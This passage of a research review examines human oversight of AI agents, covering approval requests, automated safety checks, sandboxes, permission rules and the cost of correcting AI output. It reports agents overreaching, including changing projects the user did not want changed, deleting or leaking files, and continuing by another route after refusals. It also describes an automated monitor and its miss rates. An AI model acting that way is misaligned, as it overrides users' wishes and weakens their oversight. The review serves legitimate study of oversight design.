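The survey answers are more useful for showing what people look for in a request. Three quarters of respondents say they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Two thirds are less likely to approve an action that does not fit the task. Almost all are more comfortable with read-only requests. These are sensible shortcuts, and they should catch an agent that asks to delete a folder while fixing a typo. They are much less effective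 against a harmful action of a familiar type that seems to belong to the task.

These users are mainly trying to judge whether an action is part of what they wanted done, but each request is for permission to run a particular command. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. It had permission for all of those changes, but the interviewee had not wanted them. Refusals can also be unclear. Another interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

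Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without approval requests, and in 31 the requests were uninformative (some reports involved both). A typical request shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. A command that runs a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves everything in the script.

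In this collection, people more often saw no approval request at all than saw an unclear one. The collection is not a fair sample of ordinary use, since people post about disasters, and problems with user review were rarely the only factor. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the tool's own safeguards contributed to 218. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two user problems are connected, because people switch off requests that are too frequent and tell them too little.

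### Fewer and clearer requests

A natural remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary guards for a coding agent, one that asks the user about five actions and one that asks about hundreds. The user who gets five requests reads each one carefully. The user who gets hundreds is clicking "approve" automatically by the three-hundredth and lets a malicious action through, so the second guard produces a worse result even though it nominally provides more oversight.

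The refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment, taken at face value, allow a rough estimate of how many dangerous actions a selective guard must flag to do better than one that asks about everything. The rates were 17% for a fresh user and 5% for a tired one. A guard that asks about everything would therefore stop 5% of dangerous actions late in the session. A guard that asks rarely enough to keep the user fresh would stop 17% of the dangerous actions it flags, so it does better if it flags more than 5/17, or about 30%, of all dangerous actions. That threshold is low, but even a guard that flagged every dangerous action would stop only 17%, so asking less often isn't enough unless people also read the remaining requests differently.

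Clearer requests help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that look harmless one at a time. In its example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file name is ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that the user has already forbidden sending this data.

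Eighty unpaid volunteers each received one of four kinds of request and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
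| The same facts, organised around the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The volunteers became slightly more reluctant to approve anything, but that explains only part of the improvement. On the pooled figures, their sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the consequence summary. Most of the gain came from giving people more information, and it is uncertain whether organising that information around the consequence helps further. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the summary and the log did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

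Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe actions, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The people, tasks and commands were too different for an exact comparison. But if people refuse fewer unsafe requests when such requests are rare, we would expect the volunteers to refuse more, since half of the requests they saw were unsafe and judging requests was their only task.

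Clear requests also take time. At 33 seconds each, 50 requests would take nearly half an hour, about twice as long as with the short description. If designers want people to read requests of this quality, their tool can't show many of them.

### Rules and sandboxes

Users could instead decide some requests in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each of them supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, in which it took 18 actions involving email, travel, money and personal data. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

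One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The remaining participants set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The rule-writers blocked 39.6% of the overreach. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6%, and those who had the model's help blocked 53.9%. Only the gap between the rule-writers and the people who decided on every action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The model in this study never blocked anything itself, so the result is not evidence about automated checks that block actions.

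The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when they were asked about overreaching actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Users had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked overreach with no downside that day, but 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for it. They had no way of knowing how "never" would turn out, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

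It is not clear why the rule-writers were so lenient. Selection may explain part of the 67%, since anyone firmly opposed to a kind of action could write "never" and would not be asked about it. But it cannot explain the low total of 39.6%, which includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. People may have felt already protected because they had written some rules. Participants reported similarly high control under all three arrangements, even though the rules protected them less. Some of the overreach may also have been welcome, since all 31 rule-writers who were asked to approve a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight said yes.

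Yan's results also fit poorly with the idea that people will read requests more carefully if they receive fewer. The rule-writers received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, and approved more of the overreach. People with the model's help received ten, most of which deserved a refusal, and were no stricter than those who saw all 18. A day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter. The rules also did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

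A *sandbox* restricts where an agent can act, for example to one folder without network access, so the user has less need to judge each command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled environment. But useful work often requires access to something outside the sandbox. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes prevented agents from running tests or building the program, and the tool then asked for permission to repeat the command outside the sandbox. After enough of these requests, people switch the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, which the agent can still delete.

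Zhong and colleagues propose holding all of an agent's file changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The user then has one review at the end instead of hundreds of requests. In their tests, agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the changes in the other three stayed in the staging area, where a user could still reject them. Staging cannot protect a password once the agent has read it, so the system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. The approach also depends on the user reading the final list of changes.

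### Handing the decision to an automated check

Claude Code's auto mode removes most approval requests by having a second AI model decide whether to allow an action. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. For most other actions, the second model receives the user's messages and a record of what the agent has done, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

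When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it tested the mode's check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The check missed 17% of these, about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

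In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the dangerous commands were unrelated to anything the tester had asked for, so the check had little to mistake for consent. The 89% figure may therefore be too high for everyday overreach. However, the check has changed since March. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

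The check does worst when it is unclear what the user has authorised. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which 81% of the actions that needed stopping got through. Many of these were file edits, which the check did not review. The 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use, since the testers chose the scenarios to be hard, but people often give agents vague instructions.

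Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Both figures would be far lower across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

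Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attackers from misleading an agent through the material it reads.

Wang and colleagues object on principle, arguing that only the user can reliably say what the user wants, and that any model, however capable, will sometimes guess wrong when it infers this from an imprecise instruction. In April 2026, they found approval requests in 15 of 21 agent products and wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That description was soon out of date. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription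 plans. By December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it was the standard starting mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Users can switch back to manual approval at any time, and Claude Code never automatically approves some actions, such as those covered by a user's own "ask" rule.

Under automated review, software corrects single commands instead of a person, so the user does not regain practical control over them. The user gives up a nominal control, the chance to refuse each action beforehand, in return for protection. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user changes from a gate to a switch. This would have been a good exchange for the testers, who refused the dangerous command 143 times in 1,053, since the check would have caught 137 of those 143 anyway. Someone who reads every command has more to lose. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression"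 for such users, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users could gain practical control elsewhere if they spent the attention they save on questions only they can answer, such as whether a plan is right or whether "clean up" was meant to include other people's work. The check typically makes mistakes on questions of this kind, so it would make sense to reserve approval requests for cases where the user's consent is in doubt. Little evidence yet shows where the saved attention goes. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Early adopters may already have been more productive, but if auto mode caused even part of the increase, some of the saved attention is going into producing more code, which someone also has to review.

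## The effort of making a correction

Someone who has noticed a mistake and decided that it matters still has to get it fixed. That usually takes several steps, and people may give up at any of them. The effort is a large part of c, the cost of intervening, and it depends heavily on the tool's design.

### The parts of a correction

In a task from Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, an analyst has a table of data-science salaries and asks an AI tool which ten jobs pay best for people working remotely for American companies. The AI writes a short program that keeps only the rows where the company's location is exactly "US". Suppose the table mixes two-letter and three-letter country codes, so some American companies are listed under "USA". The program leaves them out without an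 error message, and the ranking looks fine. The analyst notices only that it uses fewer rows than expected.

Correcting this assumption has six stages. In an ordinary chat, the analyst has to write a new prompt. Some tools instead list the AI's assumptions and let the user edit them.

| Stage | New prompt in a chat | Editable list of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Find where the error arose | Read the code until the faulty filter turns up | Read the list until "location is US" turns up |
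| Find the control | Go to the message box | Click on the assumption |
| Express the change | Say which filter is wrong, what it should do instead, and what should stay the same | Change "is" to "contains" |
| Apply it | Send the message and wait | Submit the edit and wait |
| Check the result | Reread the new code, then look at the new ranking | Check that the new code follows the assumption, then look at the new ranking |
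| Repair side effects | Ask again for anything the AI has undone | Redo any later edits that the tool has discarded |

If each thing to say or check counts as one step, the chat takes nine steps and the editable list takes seven. The two steps saved are in expressing the change, and the list also shortens some of the others. In a preliminary study of 15 people using a chat tool, Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that the AI's average response contained 24 lines of code and 134 words of commentary. At that length, an analyst who reads the code once to find the filter and again to check the new version reads 48 lines to change one word. The list still leaves the waiting, the checking and the repairs.

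Checking matters here because the obvious edit may be wrong. "Contains US" brings back the companies listed under "USA", but also includes any listed under "AUS", for Australia, or "RUS", for Russia. One participant in the later experiment asked the AI for this change. It is harmless only if the table has no such codes.

An analyst who can program might prefer to edit the faulty line of code. This leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so there is less to check and repair, but the list of assumptions no longer matches what the program does.

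In the preliminary study, participants used 36 of their 301 prompts to correct an assumption the AI had made. They often lost track of the long conversation and wanted an undo button. Because there wasn't one, one participant asked the AI to "undo the last step", and another told it to ignore the earlier data cleaning and start again. These users had to rely on the AI to reconstruct the earlier state and then check that it had, whereas a restore point would have brought that state back exactly.

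### An experiment with editable assumptions

Kazemitabaar and colleagues built three versions of a data-analysis tool on GPT-4 Turbo, which current models have long surpassed. The chat version displayed the AI's assumptions but did not let users edit them or the code. The stepwise version split the task into small steps, each with editable assumptions and code. The phasewise version covered the whole task at once in three editable parts: assumptions about the data and the desired output, a plan, and the code.

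Eighteen people who regularly analyse data in the programming language Python did two tasks with each version. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI got every task wrong in ten trial runs per version. They told participants that catching the AI's mistakes was their responsibility, and gave a hint about what was still wrong when someone declared a task finished too early.

| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
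|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control, compared with chat | – | Higher | Higher |
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks left unsolved (of 36) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time per solved task | 9.1 min | 9.8 min | 11.0 min |

Participants felt more in control with both editable versions and found it easier to step in and fix errors. These differences were statistically reliable, but the differences in hints and time were not, and too few tasks went unsolved to compare the versions on that measure. In 31 of the 108 attempts, people said they had finished while errors remained. Almost everyone eventually corrected the errors, but only because a researcher told them to keep looking, which does not happen at work. The number of hints people needed is therefore a better guide to practical control than the final success rate. People needed fewer hints with the editable versions, but 18 participants are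 too few to tell whether this advantage is real.

Easier corrections saved no time, likely in part because users of the editable versions had more to read before they saw a result. Participants also found the phasewise version significantly more overwhelming than the chat. The timings are rough because people were thinking aloud as they worked.

Keeping edits short may matter more because it makes people willing to intervene than because it saves time. One participant said that in the stepwise version they "were not scared" to change what the AI was doing, because "it was just a couple of lines". With the chat version, the same person copied a line of code into the message box, edited it there, and asked the AI to put it back. Another said that when the assumptions were fixed, they tended to accept them uncritically. If that is common, an edit button also affects whether people look for errors.

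The experiment cannot show how much of the extra feeling of control came from the editable assumptions, because the stepwise and phasewise versions also let people edit code and ask the AI questions in a side panel. The chat version had neither feature. Some of the extra feeling of control probably came from being able to fix a line of code by hand.

### Users who cannot find the control

Participants in that experiment had a ten-minute tutorial on each version, so they knew which controls existed. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) gave 31 people much less help. None had used an agent before, and the interviewer mostly declined to answer questions about the interface. Each person spent an hour on two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with the agents Manus and Operator. OpenAI has since absorbed Operator into another product, so some of the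 faults the study found may be gone.

Participants were often unsure how to control the agent, Operator, or how to recover from its errors. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Many did not realise that anything had gone wrong, because Operator usually froze without a message. Some blamed their own computer or their own lack of knowledge about the tool.

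Even a visible control could confuse people. Operator's "Take Over" function was meant for users to do tasks such as signing in to a website and then hand control back. Some participants thought the agent was telling them to make the slides themselves. One complained that it was like giving someone a job and having it thrown back. Manus accepted new instructions mid-task, but people hesitated to send any in case they derailed it. One participant wanted a pause button and another wanted a stop button.

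Others knew roughly what they wanted but could not put it into words. They wanted "better images" or slides that were "less text-heavy", and would have preferred to edit the slides directly. One asked Manus to remove a block of text from a slide, and this seemed to take longer than making the other seven slides. Several concluded that starting again would be quicker than asking for changes. Shome and colleagues did not count how many corrections people needed but abandoned, but they show that someone can have the technical means to intervene without knowing how to use them.

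### Feeling in control and exercising control

*Felt control* is how much influence people say they have over a system. *Exercised control* is the influence they use by editing, rejecting or redirecting its work. Practical control differs from both because it concerns the corrections that the work needs. A person can feel in charge and make dozens of changes while leaving the one serious error uncorrected. Kazemitabaar and colleagues measured felt control and say that future work should measure actual control.

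Psychologists had already found that a little control can greatly affect how people feel about a system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal publication 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied why people avoid algorithms they know are imperfect, even when the algorithms do better than humans. Participants predicted high-school students' ranks on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100, and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 points on average.

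In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, 76% chose it. The second study, with 816 people, varied how much people could adjust the forecasts. Of those who could change nothing, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust by either ten or five points and 68% of those who could adjust by two.

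This model's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average, so people who could adjust them by at most two points could correct little of the error. They still chose the model about as often as people who could adjust by up to ten points. On average, people who chose the model used less than the full adjustment they were allowed, changing its forecasts by 1.3 points under the two-point limit and by 5.0 points under the ten-point limit.

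The model forecast better than the participants did, so accepting its forecasts helped them, and their changes often made its forecasts worse. In the third study, participants made one round of forecasts and then chose a method for a second round. In the second round, those who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten points were off by 17.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust them freely and 24.5 for those who chose to rely on themselves. Participants picked their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

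Participants who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were also more willing to use it unchanged in the second: about 30% chose to, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it. Part of the gap may exist because people who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own and so had not learned how inaccurate those would be. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an edit button will keep users critical, because having one may reassure them enough that they stop editing. This does little harm if the model is good, but users could come to trust a bad model just as much.

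Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, compared the accuracy of automation with how easily people could modify its results. Their 750 online participants played a game in which, according to the textbook chapter *Intro to HCI 20 Automation*, they operated a simulated crane and could keep using the automation or continue by hand. When the results were easy to modify, satisfaction stayed the same even if the automation was very inaccurate, so satisfaction was a poor measure of how well the automation worked. Participants strongly preferred manual control overall, even though it was much slower and even when the manual controls were very poor.

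A later study by Schaap and colleagues (2023), summarised by AIhub, also concluded that people accept automated decisions because of the benefits and the control they have, rather than because of who or what decides. In robotics, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) considers a measure that might let a robot monitor and maintain its user's sense of agency in real time, which could make such robots more pleasant to use. But designers who aim only at the feeling of agency could give people something like the two-point adjustment, which satisfied users without letting them correct much.

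In an experiment on image editing, however, people liked a tool that made them feel less in control. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, an editor called Atelier. A user might type "make the leaves pop", and the AI would respond with a few sliders, such as one for leaf contrast, already set to suggested values. The user could move, remove or ignore them. Twelve practitioners edited one photograph with these AI-composed controls and another with the same editor without them. Both versions had the full set of ordinary editing tools.

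Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the AI-composed controls, and the other had no preference. But they rated their sense of control lower when using these controls (p = 0.046). In a direct comparison of the two versions, six felt more in control without the AI-composed controls, three felt more in control with them, and three saw no difference. The evidence for the drop in ratings is fairly weak because the sample was small and this was one of many comparisons.

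Exercised control seemed to move the other way: the participants' own edits rose from about 11 a minute to about 26, while the time they spent hardly changed. On average, they accepted 35% of the AI's proposals unchanged. More edits do not necessarily mean more influence, because some may have fixed poor suggestions. The count may also be inflated, since moving one of Atelier's main sliders can change several underlying values. The experiment provides little evidence about practical control because it included no planted error for participants to find.

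Amin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the lower ratings. Users could adjust whatever the AI proposed, but the AI had interpreted the request and chosen which sliders to show. They distinguish control over *execution* (how to carry out a proposal) from control over *framing* (which options are on offer). One participant noticed that they were more likely to accept a suggestion that fitted the project, even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

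The salary analyst could have the same problem. If the AI's list of assumptions leaves out the rule about company locations, the analyst can edit every item on the list without correcting the error. The list might make the omission harder to notice, because it looks complete. Some participants in the data-analysis experiment waited to see a result before correcting the AI, because the assumptions and plan weren't detailed enough to show how it would handle something.

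### The work that easier controls add

*Direct manipulation* means changing something directly, for instance by moving a slider or retyping a word, instead of describing the change to the AI. It suits people who know exactly what they want to change. When they have only a vague idea, writing a message may be less work, and five of the 18 participants in the data-analysis experiment sometimes preferred to do that. One of the five could predict how a prompt would affect the result but not how editing an assumption would.

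Direct controls also have limits that a message does not. An Atelier user moved the sliders all the way up and still found the effect too weak. A tool that offers both direct controls and messages lets people switch when one fails, but it makes the screen busier.

When users can edit intermediate steps, one correction can undo others. In the stepwise and phasewise versions, changing an early assumption made the tool regenerate everything after it, and the new version lost any edits to later steps. The tool kept the old version in a separate tab, but users had to redo their edits in the new one. One participant discovered this by losing work. Others avoided early edits they would otherwise have made because repairing the side effects took too much effort. In some cases, an edited assumption also appeared to have no effect on the AI's output, which made the edit what Sterz and colleagues call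 a pseudo-option.

In Atelier, once a user sets a value by hand, moving the main slider no longer changes it. Protecting manual changes this way is simple for brightness and contrast, which can vary separately, but harder for a program, where a later step may no longer make sense after an earlier one changes. As a compromise, a participant in the data-analysis experiment suggested that the tool highlight the parts an edit had made invalid but leave them in place. The user would then know what to recheck without rereading everything.

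People also have to read the intermediate steps when nothing is wrong. Suppose reading a list of assumptions takes one minute per analysis and saves four minutes whenever a correction is needed. The list then saves time overall only if more than one analysis in four needs correcting. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the experiment favoured the editable versions, because every task contained errors. Even so, they were not faster. As AI tools make fewer mistakes, such lists will save less time. They could still be worth reading for the errors they help people notice, especially where a mistake has serious consequences.

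Good defaults spare users some of this work, because people who do nothing still get a reasonable result. Atelier's users liked that the sliders started at sensible values, and some said the suggestions saved them a search through hundreds of settings. But defaults also make it easy to stop too soon. One participant admitted getting hooked on the AI's suggestions and thinking a little less.

One argument against making controls too easy comes from *You should not control what you do not understand* (2020), which warns that giving users control over an AI model may be dangerous if they do not properly understand how it works. The analyst who types "contains US" faces a mild version of this danger, because a two-second edit can add Australian salaries to an American ranking. Removing the edit button would leave the original error in place, so it would be better to show the effect of the edit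 immediately, for example by listing the rows it adds.

Users can also change a tool's settings to avoid making the same correction every day. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people seldom do this, partly because the settings are far from where the problem comes up. Sreedhar and colleagues built an email tool that users could change by describing what they wanted in a chat, and eight people used it for three days.

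All eight participants got a feature that met a real need, but the features closely resembled examples the researchers had shown them. People may need to see what they can change before they think of changing it. One participant, who wanted a page for financial newsletters, went through four rounds of fixes on the first day and asked for another change on the second. When the tool got stuck, the researchers finished the job with a separate coding agent, so the study understates how much work users would have to do on their own.

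The new features needed checking too. One moved urgent emails to the top of the inbox but sometimes included messages that were not urgent. Its user could mark these as wrong, but wanted the tool to learn from the corrections. Another participant set up automatic replies to routine questions from students and did not check what the system wrote. A faulty reply rule produces the same mistake in every reply until someone notices.

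## Waiting for output and the cost of trying again

Correcting an AI system's work often means asking it to do the work again. *Generation latency*, the time between requesting output and being able to use it, may be a few seconds for a chat answer and ten minutes or more for a video. The user waits for the original output and again for every attempt to fix it.

### When another attempt is worth the wait

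Suppose a teacher asks an AI tool for a short animated film about the water cycle, and in one scene the arrow for evaporation points down. Each new version takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of getting the arrow right, so the teacher will need two attempts on average, or 20 minutes. Redrawing the arrow by hand takes 12 minutes, so it is the better choice. If each new version took 10 seconds, the expected wait would be 20 seconds, and it would be better to let the tool try again.

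The teacher could also leave the arrow alone and spend five minutes of the lesson explaining the mistake.

| | New version takes 10 minutes | New version takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate until the arrow is right | 20 min | 20 s |
| Regenerate once, then repair by hand if necessary | 16 min | 6 min 10 s |
| Repair by hand | 12 min | 12 min |
| Accept the flaw | 5 min | 5 min |

With the slow tool, the quickest option is to show the class a film with a mistake in it. The teacher has noticed the mistake, cares about it and has every right to change it, just as with the fast tool. With the fast tool, a flaw is worth fixing if leaving it in would waste more than 20 seconds. With the slow one, that threshold rises to 12 minutes, or 20 minutes if the teacher cannot edit animations.

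For someone who would otherwise repair the flaw by hand, another attempt pays off if

T < s × M,

where T is the wait, s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and M is the time a manual repair takes. The teacher's limit is 0.5 × 12 = 6 minutes.

A new version can also spoil parts that were good. Say the film has five other scenes that the teacher likes, and each has a 90% chance of surviving regeneration. All five survive 59% of the time, so the chance of a fully satisfactory version falls from 50% to about 30%, and the expected wait rises to 34 minutes. With the fast tool it rises only to 34 seconds, but the teacher now has to watch every version through. If that takes a minute each time, the process takes about four minutes with the fast tool, and most of that is watching time, which faster generation can't reduce.

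The calculation assumes that each attempt is as likely to succeed as the one before. But if the tool has misunderstood the request, the next attempt will probably fail too, and the teacher should give up sooner. The calculation also counts the whole wait as lost time. A teacher who can mark homework for eight of every ten minutes loses only four minutes over two attempts, so regenerating is again the option that loses the least time, unless the lesson starts in 15 minutes, since two attempts take 20.

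### An experiment on waiting for help

Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *To Use or Not to Use*, tested how well people make a similar calculation. Their 508 online participants did paint-by-numbers puzzles, pressing number keys to fill a 15-by-15 grid with four colours. A tool called Assisted Fill stood in for generative AI. After a wait, it filled the whole grid but got some cells wrong, and participants had to find and correct the errors before they could finish.

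The researchers used 15 waiting times, from 0 to 210 seconds, and 16 error rates, from 0% to 75%. At 75%, the tool did no better than colouring at random. Each participant did one puzzle by hand and one with the tool, knowing its wait and error rate beforehand. Participants then said how long they would wait for a tool with the same error rate, and what error rate they would accept from a tool with the same wait. The researchers repeatedly asked them to finish as fast as possible, and paid them a fixed sum however long they took.

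The tool saves time if waiting and repairing together take less time than doing the puzzle by hand. One participant needed 180 seconds to do the puzzle by hand and 50 seconds to repair the tool's mistakes when its error rate was 35%. For this person, the tool saved time at any wait below 180 − 50 = 130 seconds, but they would wait no longer than 45 seconds. They would have turned down a 90-second wait that saved them 40 seconds.

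The same participant's tool took 150 seconds, which left 30 seconds for repairs. At about 1.6 cells a second, the participant could fix 47 of the 225 cells in that time, so the tool saved time at error rates up to 21%, but the participant would accept only 10%.

Qiao and colleagues use the term *gulf of impatience* for cases where people refuse help that would save them time. When participants chose a maximum wait, this happened most at error rates of 5–15% and waits of 25–100 seconds. In the *gulf of overreliance*, people accept help that slows them down. This happened with a tool that was fast but got most of the cells wrong, and with one that was nearly always right but took two minutes or more. People chose well when the tool was both fast and accurate, or both slow and inaccurate.

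Two thirds of the participants said they had estimated how long each method would take. About 39% mentioned a gut feeling about how long a wait was tolerable, and some used both. One used 30 seconds as a guide because YouTube advertisements supposedly last no longer than that. Participants who estimated the times chose about as well as those who did not.

The two gulfs may not be separate biases, because imprecise answers would produce much of the same pattern. If people's answers scatter around the right one, some will refuse waits just below the break-even point and others will accept waits just above it. Scatter matters little when the tool is clearly good or clearly bad. At an error rate of 75%, repairs take almost as long as the whole puzzle, so the right maximum wait is close to zero. Nobody can answer less than zero, so nearly every mistake there will look like overreliance. People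 lose time either way, but a designer who tries to correct a general impatience may be responding partly to noise.

The experiment tested whether people choose to use assistance, not whether they interrupt it or ask for another attempt. The participants also had numbers to work from, while most users have to guess how long a retry will take and how good it will be. Most users therefore probably don't make better decisions than the participants did.

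### Waits of seconds and waits of minutes

Short delays seem to have little effect on behaviour while people are committed to a task. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do three short writing tasks with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Its answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then appeared at the same speed for everyone. The number of prompts people sent did not change reliably with the delay. The type of task mattered more. People sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creative work, such as writing a slogan, and 5.1 for giving advice.

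The delay did affect how thoughtful people found the answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated answers that began after 2 seconds at 5.8 and those that began after 9 or 20 seconds at 6.1, although the same model wrote them all. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Someone who believes this may check a slow answer less carefully. This is speculation, because the experiment did not measure checking and people's trust in the answers did not change reliably with the delay.

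Tan and colleagues collected little data on retries, since only 16 people regenerated an answer and only 13 edited an earlier prompt. Participants also could not redirect the AI while it was answering, because the interface disabled its controls until the answer was complete. Twelve people reported changing their approach because of the delays, for example by putting more into each prompt to avoid another round. Seven of them were in the 20-second group, which may be an early sign of how longer waits affect users.

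These participants also had a paid task to finish, whereas ordinary users can leave. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and compare the answers. When the servers were busy, answers of the same length from the same model took longer to arrive, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wait from that of the content. In 324,029 conversations, each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 22%. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of waits. Logs of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies pointed in the same direction. Many follow-up questions have nothing to do with errors, but a visitor who leaves without asking one also gives up the chance to correct the answer.

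Waits of many minutes appear to have a stronger effect. In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) watched 24 people use Marble, a commercial tool that turns a written description into a 3D scene the user can walk through. Each scene took roughly 8 to 16 minutes to generate, and a few took more than 30. Participants in this study had to edit the description and regenerate the whole scene to change anything. They became reluctant to test changes when the result was uncertain and slow to arrive. They still wanted specific improvements, such as adding a missing object, but often stopped before they were satisfied.

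The participants waited a long time for each attempt (T in the teacher's example), had a low chance of success (s) and could not repair anything by hand. One participant asked for a single table and three people on a sofa, but the new scene did not reliably show them. Another added details to his description and saw no change, then wrote a new one from scratch and got exactly what he wanted. If each attempt took 12 minutes and had an even chance of success, fixing one flaw would take 24 minutes on average, and the creative part of the session lasted only 30 to 45 minutes.

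The session was also short, so the delay may not explain everything. Even a patient participant could have made no more than about five scenes in that time. Generation also used up credits, and one participant ran out before the third scene. Several people could not find the button for revising an earlier prompt. Pyae had no comparison group using a faster version of Marble, so the study can't show how much of the reluctance came from waiting.

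The studies suggest that people tolerate a wait of a few seconds but start to limit their attempts when each one takes minutes. None of these experiments varied the wait from seconds to many minutes within one task, so it is unclear how long a wait triggers the change or how abrupt it is. The typical Claude Code turn of about 45 seconds falls in the untested gap between Tan and colleagues' longest delay and Pyae's shortest. It is also unclear whether waiting makes people leave errors they have noticed uncorrected. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the output and randomly varying the wait for a new version.

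### Whether time already spent makes people keep poor output

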